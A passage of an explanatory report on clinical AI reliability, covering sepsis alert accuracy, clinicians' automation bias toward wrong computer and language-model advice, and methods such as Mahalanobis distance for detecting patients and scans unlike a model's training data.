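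Accurate alerts can overwhelm staff too. The University of Michigan had paused the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But it points out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who really were in danger.

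In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems that had tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When thresholds were set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

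Even the better model is wrong about three-quarters or more of the patients it flags. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a Boston-area hospital system, reports sepsis in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalizations, or 3.3%. The new model's sensitivity was 62%, so it flagged about 650 of the hospitalizations with sepsis. Its specificity was 87.6%, so it also flagged about 3,830 of the 30,902 without sepsis. The positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

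Two of the health systems in Wong and colleagues' study show the effect of the base rate. The model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of the patients it flagged in Cleveland had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

However, a hospital can't predict from the base rate alone how often its alerts will be correct. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, but the alerts were correct less often in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). The model flagged almost a third of the older patients without sepsis, but rarely flagged young patients without it. It also missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the young.

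Alerts look less accurate when each score is judged separately than when the whole hospital stay is judged. A score that crosses the threshold days before sepsis develops counts as a success over the whole stay, but it may not help a nurse decide what to do now. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues, using a version not tuned to their patients, found 24 false alerts for every true one over eight hours.

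Both teams also simulated muting, in which an alert silences further alerts about the same patient for eight hours. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but left most of them false. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

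The C/B rule is also hard to apply to these scores, because a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study. A hospital that wants to alert staff at, say, a 10% risk has to work out from its own records which score matches that risk.

These studies also don't establish how much the alerts help patients. In Wong and colleagues' study, the median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the health system, so some benefit is possible. But their definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem because their hospitals ran the model without showing clinicians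 its scores, but their study therefore can't show how clinicians would have responded to the alerts.

### How people respond to false alarms

Laboratory experiments show those responses more clearly because researchers can set an alarm's accuracy in advance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a moving target centered with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so 56% of its alarms were true. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

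Students took 0.41 seconds to respond to a true alarm when the alarm was perfect, and 1.69 seconds when it often gave false alarms. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to report the same failures, so responses were slower with the unreliable alarm than with none. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The students who had frequent false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones, so they were not ignoring the alarm. Dixon and colleagues think they checked the gauge before answering. Each group had only about eight students, and they had at least 18 seconds to answer, which a clinician with other patients waiting may not have.

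People who can't easily check whether alarms are true may respond to only some of them. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually a poor strategy. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* describes two buttons, one of which pays out on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who divides their presses 70 to 30 wins 58% of the time.

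In the 1,000-case example, a clinician who checked a random 30% of the flags to match the detector's 30% accuracy would make about 40 checks and find about 12 of the 50 errors. Unless the clinician can quickly see which flags are more plausible, they should check all of them if the checks are worth the effort and none otherwise. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study could tell true alarms from false ones to some extent, responding to 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones.

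A warning can be useful even if it sometimes gives false alarms. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite repeated findings of the cry-wolf effect, but also driving-simulator studies in which people braked sooner with warnings that had a false-alarm rate above 20% than with no warning. The time it takes to check a warning may explain some of the difference, since a driver can look up at the road in an instant, while a doctor may have to open a patient's chart and read the test results.

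### Trusting an alarm's silence

An alarm also affects what people do when it is silent. In 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precautions when it doesn't. (This is narrower than relying on a system's advice in general.) In principle, compliance should depend only on how often the alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. In the 1,000-case example, the flags are correct 30% of the time and silence is correct 98.8% of the time, so a clinician has good reason to doubt the flags but trust the silence.

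False alarms can make people less willing to trust an alarm's silence. In Dixon and colleagues' study, students whose alarm often sounded falsely but never missed a failure could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they steered worse than students with no alarm, even on trials when their alarm stayed silent, which suggests that they kept watching the gauge. Missed failures had a more limited effect. Students whose alarm missed most failures responded to its true alarms as quickly as those with a perfect alarm.

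Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar asymmetry with alarms that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. Before each image, they saw either a red cue, meaning the digit was there, or a green cue, meaning it was not. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right. When 95% of the red cues were correct, the students also trusted the green ones. When only 75% were correct, the green cues had no measurable effect on their answers, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no measurable effect on how students responded to the red ones.

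Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms damage trust more than misses because people notice them more easily. But Wiczorek and colleagues displayed both cues equally clearly and gave feedback on every trial, so visibility alone cannot explain their result. They suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, and so stop trusting the absence of an alarm as soon as they doubt the system.

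If clinicians behave like these students, a reliability warning that is usually false could add to their work in two ways, because they would check the flagged cases and still keep checking the unflagged ones. The extra checking would catch some of the errors that the detector missed. But both experiments used students and events that occurred half the time. Clinicians who rarely see a real event may learn to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm, even if the alarm is often false.

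*The message matters* provides some evidence that people trust an all-clear for rare events. In its experiments, participants searched for cancers that were seldom present, and they missed more of them when a computer aid displayed "No Recall" than when it displayed "Recall". Part of this difference may be due to the "Recall" message helping people find cancers they would otherwise have missed.

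## How often do clinicians follow advice that is wrong?

A clinician who trusts a mistaken all-clear has usually found earlier ones to be right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids. They argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap because, in both, people shift attention from checking the machine to something else.

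### Why people stop checking

A doctor who reads ECGs between appointments may at first measure each tracing before she looks at the computer's label. Because measuring rarely changes anything and patients are waiting, she soon only glances at the tracing. When a label is wrong, she either doesn't look at the evidence against it or looks too briefly to recognize it.

People are more likely to become complacent about a system that has been highly reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency also depends on workload: it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone with nothing else to do gives up little by watching a reliable machine.

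Tiredness does not always make people check advice less, even though checking takes effort. In one simulation, 32 engineering students ran a life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, once in the daytime and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. They knew that the aid was reliable but not perfect. When they were short of sleep, they checked its diagnoses more carefully but did worse on their secondary tasks. They may have known that they were impaired and put their remaining effort into the main task. A doctor at the end of a night shift is less able to do this if all her tasks are urgent.

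People can also see contrary evidence but give it too little weight because the computer disagrees. This may be why wrong advice can do more damage than no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave people a run of correct advice on a simulated control task and then either a wrong diagnosis or none. The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than the missing one. When an expected diagnosis is missing, people can at least tell that they have to work it out themselves.

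### Early evidence from ECGs, X-rays and mammograms

Some early research on overreliance in doctors used computer interpretations of ECGs. In a 2003 trial by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. They were more accurate overall with it. When the interpretation was wrong, they agreed with it about two-thirds of the time when they saw it, and made the same mistake about one-third of the time when they didn't. The agreement therefore can't all be attributed to overreliance.

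Wrong advice can also change what a doctor does without changing how the doctor reads the test. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave residents the same ECG either with or without an incorrect computer reading. The residents' own interpretations did not differ between the groups, but 30% of those who saw the incorrect reading recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who read the ECG as showing too little blood flow, 54% of those who saw the incorrect reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. The experiment used only one ECG, so the effect may be larger or smaller with others. Still, researchers who only ask doctors to interpret a test can miss part of the effect of wrong advice on patients.

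In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the source of advice about chest X-rays matters. They had 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each review eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

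Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. A hospital whose doctors say they are skeptical of AI should therefore not assume that they will catch the AI's errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine whether a woman needs further tests. They also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

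The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that inexperienced radiologists assigned mammograms to the correct category almost 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones. Some of the wrong categories would have led to the same care as the correct ones, so these errors are not a count of missed cancers. The drop in accuracy also includes any benefit from correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones if correct suggestions helped the radiologists at all.

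### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models can give reasons along with a diagnosis, and the reasons can sound convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

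The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional references and were also offered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors were offered these recommendations without added errors, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

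Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

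These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the unadjusted difference in scores on the three altered cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, their scores on the altered cases were about 33 points lower. Many doctors must still have resisted the errors, because on the same assumption about the sound cases, the second group's leading diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the altered ones.

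Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads a plausible but wrong opinion from a specialist may also do badly, and that would not be called automation bias. Under its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial had only two groups, and both received recommendations from ChatGPT, so it could not distinguish automation bias from the effect of wrong information in general.

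To test whether doctors defer to machines in particular, a trial would need a control group that received the same wrong text labeled as a human colleague's opinion. It would also need a group that received the correct text under the human label, since doctors might trust a colleague more whether or not the colleague is right. Researchers could then compare how much the errors lowered scores under each label. If errors lowered scores by 12 points under both the ChatGPT and colleague labels, there would be no sign of a bias toward automation in particular. If they lowered scores by 12 points under the ChatGPT label but only 5 under the colleague label, the 7-point difference would be due to the belief that the advice came from a machine.

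Gaube and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, and its result supports the objection, since wrong advice did about as much harm under either label. It doesn't settle the question for language models, because its doctors received brief advice with every X-ray, while Qazi and colleagues' doctors chose whether to consult a longer, reasoned answer. A doctor who chooses to consult ChatGPT may already trust it more than the average doctor does.

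The trial also had no group without recommendations, so it cannot show whether doctors given partly wrong recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. The graders rewarded good evidence and sensible next steps, and doctors could have taken both from ChatGPT's correct answers. Some of the gap between 84.9% and 73.3% may have arisen because doctors lost this help, not because they were misled. Adding a group that used only conventional references would separate the two effects.

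The objection matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because a misdiagnosed patient is no better off if a human colleague could have caused the same mistake. If doctors defer to machines in particular, it may help to teach them how language models fail, but if they defer to any plausible answer they read before forming their own, it may help more to have them commit to a diagnosis first. Gaube and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, pointing out that doctors normally review a case before asking a colleague, whereas software can present its answer first, and doctors may then look for features that fit it. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group tested a different remedy, a prompt designed to make doctors adjust their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

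### When the software misses a cancer

Eye tracking can help show whether doctors skipped the evidence or saw it and discounted it, which test scores alone can't. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham used it in a pilot study of mammography published in *Radiology* in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked any that scored 10 or more.

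The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the system had failed to mark. The median reader's sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In Wickens and colleagues' experiment, missing advice did less damage than wrong advice. An unmarked mammogram is different because readers can't tell from the screen whether the software has failed or correctly found nothing.

The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. On the unmarked cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. The average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Both changes were statistically significant and in the direction the attention account predicts, but changes of about 6% and 4% are unlikely to explain a drop of 32 percentage points by themselves. Readers may have looked at the cancers almost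 as long as before but paid less attention to them, or noticed something odd and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Even on 14 normal mammograms that the system had wrongly marked, the median reader's specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. On one of these mammograms, six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on their own, but only two did so after the system displayed three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. More marks slowed the readers down, from 25 seconds for a case with none to 34 seconds for a case with four or more.

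Part of these results may instead reflect readers becoming more reluctant to call anything suspicious, which would lead them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Every reader worked without AI first, so the reluctance could have come from the software or from something else that changed between the sessions. Sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the system marked correctly could help show which explanation is right. General reluctance would lower it, while trust in the software should raise it or leave it the same. A larger study could also have half of the readers start with AI.

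### Does experience protect?

Experience in reading images gives some protection against wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to choose the correct category after a wrong suggestion, but they were still wrong more than half the time. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists given wrong advice were right in about half of the cases, compared with about 38% for the other doctors, who had less training in chest X-rays.

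These differences between groups are easier to establish than differences between individuals. Each doctor received wrong advice only twice, and Gaube and colleagues called doctors "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis both times, as 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors did. If every radiologist had an even chance of being right each time, 25% would be wrong both times and 25% right both times. Both figures were actually 28%, so there is little reason to think that some radiologists are consistently gullible and others consistently careful. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

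Experts may also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. An essay in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that doctors who oversee AI could make care worse where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. According to *Medical Economics*, highly trained people are the most likely to reject an algorithm's advice. An experienced radiologist who resists wrong suggestions may therefore also reject some correct ones. Studies need to report both kinds of error to show whether experience improves judgment or just makes people harder to persuade.

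Novices have more to gain from advice and less ability to evaluate it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which second-year medical students worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot after a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students benefited most where their reasoning was weakest, but they did not reliably recognize whether the chatbot had helped or misled them.

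Doctors cannot always rely on how certain they feel. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a study of cardiologists in training and other doctors reading ECGs, confidence correlated poorly with accuracy. In Gaube and colleagues' study, however, doctors were significantly more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. If that is typical, a doctor who feels unsure has a reason to look again, though this would not help a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis.

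Knowing about automation bias does not seem to protect people from it. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a course on evaluating a language model's answers, but errors in those answers still affected them. The course may have made them less vulnerable than other doctors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

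Experience with a particular piece of software is different from experience with a disease. These experiments lasted one or a few sessions, so they provide little evidence about what happens after months of use.

### Why these figures are not rates of harm

All of these experiments included far more wrong advice than most clinicians would tolerate from software in daily use. Researchers do this because studying rare errors would require thousands of cases. The table compares the experiments with records from the Swedish primary care study of ECG readings.

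| | Wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues: chest X-rays | 2 of 8 cases (25%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms, after 10 correct suggestions | 12 of 40 cases (30%) |
| AuntMinnie's report on eye tracking: mammograms | 28 of 60 cases (47%) |
| Qazi and colleagues: written cases, group with added errors | 3 of 6 cases (50%) |
| *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*: patients given either diagnosis by the software | 89 of 988 patients (9%) |

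The experiments measure susceptibility, which is how likely a clinician is to follow wrong advice. How often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the Swedish records, the software was wrong about 89 of the 988 patients (9%). Doctors failed to correct 36 of those 89 readings (40%), which left 3.6% of all patients with an uncorrected wrong reading. Twelve patients, or 1.2% of the total, received anticoagulants they should not have had.

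Even the 40% may not all reflect overreliance. Some of the doctors could have misread the tracing in the same way without the software, as the residents in the 2003 trial often did. The records also cover only patients in whom the software reported one of the two rhythm disorders, so they don't show how often the software and the doctor both missed one.

Multiplying the susceptibility measured in an experiment by the error rate of a real system would be a mistake, because the two are connected. If people check less when a system has been reliable, doctors may be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion that comes once in 500 cases than one that comes in every other case, and the experiments would then underestimate susceptibility. The experiments could also overestimate it, because a doctor who diagnoses written cases or X-rays on a website has no real patient to protect and cannot return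 to the bedside or order another test. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their online format may have made doctors less careful.

More complacency does not necessarily mean more harm. Suppose a hospital replaces software that is wrong in 9% of cases with software that is wrong in 1%. If doctors let 40% of the old software's errors through, 36 patients in 1,000 are affected. With the new software, at most 10 in 1,000 can be affected, even if doctors stop checking altogether. Patients would then be safer even though doctors caught a smaller share of the errors, provided that the remaining errors were no more dangerous than the old ones.

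## How can a system recognise unfamiliar patients and data sources?

Even if software is right about 99 patients in 100, a doctor can't tell from that figure which patient it is wrong about. Learned models tend to do worse on patients who differ from those in their training data, so such a difference is one sign, available before the outcome is known, that a prediction may be wrong. Challen and colleagues warn that a model may not detect the difference and can keep making wrong predictions with high confidence. They recommend that a system withhold its prediction in such cases. Their questions for people assessing a system include whether it can identify a case outside its training data and adjust its confidence accordingly.

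An out-of-distribution input is a case unlike the data a model was trained on. Distribution shift is the broader term for a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Challen and colleagues drew on two 2016 papers about machine learning in general, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. That paper describes speech recognizers that are trained on clean recordings and do badly on noisy ones, often giving wrong answers with high confidence. In its medical example, a program gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human review. A later survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems.

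*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) helps explain the misplaced confidence. A program that sorts patients into two diagnoses draws a boundary between them, and it usually reports low confidence near the boundary and high confidence far from it. This is reasonable where there were plenty of training cases on both sides, but where there were none, the model's built-in assumptions determine where the boundary falls, so a patient's distance from it is very weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

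A model trained on adults might learn that pneumonia becomes more likely as the breathing rate rises. A healthy newborn may breathe 40 times a minute, about twice as fast as a healthy adult. The model would place the baby far on the pneumonia side of its decision boundary and report high confidence. Varshney recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features, whatever the model's confidence. He compares a model that declines to predict with an electrical fuse, which leaves the system safe when it fails.

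Confidence can even be higher on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a program to identify instruments in videos of human gallbladder surgery. When it labeled an instrument in familiar footage as a grasper, it gave that label an average probability of 79%. They then showed it robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which involved different instruments. It labeled many of these as graspers too, with an average probability of 94%.

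In *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, Challen (2019) lists other ways patients can differ from the training data, including their demographics, the stage of their disease and the machine that scanned them. He asks how a clinician who doesn't know how a model was trained can be confident that it suits a particular patient. Software can check some of this itself, starting with the individual values it receives.

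### Missing, impossible and outdated values

Laboratories report creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in either mg/dL or µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL equals about 88 µmol/L. If a new laboratory sends a normal result of 80 µmol/L (about 0.9 mg/dL) and the software reads it as 80 mg/dL, the patient appears to have a creatinine level far beyond that of severe kidney failure. A rule that rejects anything above 30 mg/dL would catch this mistake in almost any adult.

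Smaller conversion factors are more dangerous because the wrong value can look plausible. If a 70 kg adult's weight is entered in pounds by mistake, the record will show 154 kg. Some adults weigh that much, so a limit on weight alone would miss the error. The software would have to compare the entry with something else, such as the patient's height or last recorded weight.

Systems need a separate check for missing values. Challen and colleagues describe an unsafe system that predicts a low risk of disease when relevant data are missing, without telling the clinician that the prediction is unreliable. An old value can cause the same problem and is harder to notice because the field is not empty.

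In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found this problem in BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. One of its inputs is lactate, a blood test that helps doctors recognise failing circulation. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

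Noori and colleagues conclude that the model had partly learned to use recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. A clinician could mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient. Earlier researchers had looked for this effect during development and found it minor. But they had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the effect was likely to be strongest.

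A limit on the age of each input would catch this. The system could withhold the score once the lactate result was too old, or show the score with a note that it depends on yesterday's blood test. The note is more useful than a general warning that the score may be unreliable, because it shows which input is out of date, so the clinician can order a new test.

Clinicians' responses to the model may also affect how old its data are. They ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms and in 60% of comparison periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that a patient's decline could have prompted both the alarm and the test. If alarms did prompt some tests, patients with low scores would tend to have older results, which could keep their scores low.

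### Scanners, laboratories and hospitals

A model may be unable to interpret data from a new source even when every value is present and plausible. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and recommends how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. One neural network marks the tissues in the scan, and a second uses the resulting map to choose among four levels of urgency. The system made the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, about the same error rate as the two best retina specialists.

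The researchers then tried the system on 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine, and it was wrong about 46.6% of them. The new machine showed the retinas differently, though the retinas themselves were not unusual, and the first network marked some of the unfamiliar structures as extra layers of tissue. The researchers added 152 scans from the new machine to the first network's training data and left the second network unchanged. The error rate on the same patients fell to 3.4%.

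A system could prevent such errors without analyzing the image by checking which machine produced it. Scan files normally record this, so the system could compare the machine with a list of those its developers have tested it on. It could similarly check which laboratory ran a blood test or which hospital sent a record. The system would only need to notify technical staff when a new machine is first connected, rather than warn clinicians about every patient.

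The check cannot determine how much a new source will affect the system's accuracy. De Fauw and colleagues also tried the original system on 61 scans from a third type of machine, and only 16.4% of its recommendations were wrong. Refusing every scan from an untested machine would have avoided 54 wrong recommendations on the second type and lost 62 correct ones. On the third type, it would have avoided 10 wrong ones and lost 51 correct ones. Refusing may still be the right policy until staff have tested the new machine, but they need to do so promptly, or patients will miss out on recommendations that are mostly correct.

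A familiar machine can also start to produce unfamiliar data. De Fauw and colleagues mention noise and aging components as sources of variation between scans. Neither changes the machine name in the file, so the system has to examine the scans themselves to detect these problems.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Suppose two patients have blood pressures of 155/95 and 155/55. In the training data, the upper number averages 125 with a standard deviation of 15, and the lower averages 75 with a standard deviation of 10. All four readings are two standard deviations from their averages, so a check on individual values would treat the two patients alike. But the upper and lower numbers usually rise together, which makes 155/55 a much more unusual combination.

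The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Its square is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the patient's values, μ is the list of averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. With two variables, each measured in standard deviations from its average, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

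Here, a and b are the patient's two values, and r is the correlation between the variables. If r is 0.8, the patient with 155/95 has the values (2, 2) and a squared distance of (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 4.4. The patient with 155/55 has the values (2, −2) and a squared distance of (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 40. If the training data follow a bell-shaped distribution, 99% of patients like those in the data have a squared distance below 9.2. A system with a cut-off of 9.2 would flag only the patient with 155/55.

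The distance does not show what is unusual about the patient. A reading of 155/55 could come from a faulty measurement, a leaking heart valve or the stiff arteries common in old age. With a 99% cut-off, the system also flags about 1% of ordinary patients, and these false flags add up as in the earlier calculation for rare events.

A single unusual combination can go unnoticed when there are many variables, because the average squared distance equals the number of variables and the cut-off rises with it. With 50 variables, the 99% cut-off is about 76. The blood pressure of 155/55 contributes 40 to the patient's squared distance. If the other 48 variables differ from their means by typical amounts, they add about 48. The total of 88 exceeds the cut-off, so the system flags the patient. With 200 variables, the cut-off is about 249 and the patient's total is likely to be about 238, so the system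 would probably not flag the same blood pressure. Designers can avoid this by calculating separate distances for small groups of related variables.

### Distances inside a neural network

The formula works poorly on raw images. A scan has thousands or millions of pixels, and moving the patient slightly changes most of them without changing the diagnosis. A neural network converts the image, layer by layer, into shorter lists of numbers called features. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colors, and later layers to patterns that help with the network's task. A detector can calculate the average and covariance of these features for each diagnosis in the training data, then measure how far a new image lies from the nearest diagnosis.

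Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images. The detectors worked alongside networks trained to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, instruments in gallbladder surgery and Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. The hardest test used images related to the training data but different enough to make a diagnosis unreliable, such as brain scans from people with strokes or tumours. The table shows average results for four detectors on these images. The area under the curve measures how reliably a detector ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

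| What the detector uses | Area under the curve | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance in many layers | 0.96 | 12% |
| Features from a late layer combined with the network's outputs | 0.81 | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance in one late layer | 0.79 | 51% |
| The network's highest probability for any diagnosis | 0.53 | 92% |

A detector that relied on the network's confidence was barely better than chance. Detectors that measured distances in the network's feature space did better, especially when they included the early layers. Detectors that used the network's output probabilities did better on ordinary photographs, so a developer who chose a detector based on those results might choose the wrong one for a hospital.

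The best detector would probably work less well on an unexpected problem than it did in testing. Gutbrod and colleagues used both familiar and unfamiliar images to set the weight of each layer, and they tuned the detectors on samples from the same collections as the hardest test images. A hospital could not prepare a detector this way for a problem that nobody has foreseen, because it would have no examples to use.

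The best detector was also much better at recognizing new equipment than new biology. Its area under the curve was 0.99 when the main difference between tissue slides was the scanner, and it was nearly perfect when the cell type, species, scanner and institution all changed. But its performance fell considerably on slides from the same scanner and institution that showed a different type of cell. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of its success came from differences in how the images looked. A hospital could find many of those differences by checking which scanner produced the file, but that check would not reveal a new type of cell.

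Detectors can also miss a change because the network has learned to ignore it. In the surgical videos, smoke often covered parts of the picture that contained no instruments. The network was trained to identify instruments, so its features contained little information about the background. The best detector's area under the curve for smoky images was 0.65. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that smoke would probably have affected the features more if the network had been trained to recognize organs.

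Other published tests are easier. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector that decides whether an image is a brain MRI scan of the expected kind. The detector wrongly rejected one of 50 suitable scans and correctly rejected all 50 other images, which included photographs and X-rays. With only 50 images to reject, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The paper acknowledges that the test contained no brain CT scans, ultrasound images or damaged MRI scans, which would have been harder to reject.

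Easy cases still matter, because the wrong files do reach diagnostic software. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can enter a system meant for photographs of the retina, which may still produce a probability of eye disease. The study examines whether rejecting such images requires deep learning, since medical images of one kind tend to look alike. A simple detector that reliably rejects the wrong kind of image would be useful, but its success would not show that it could recognise a rare disease in a retinal photograph.

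### Comparing whole batches

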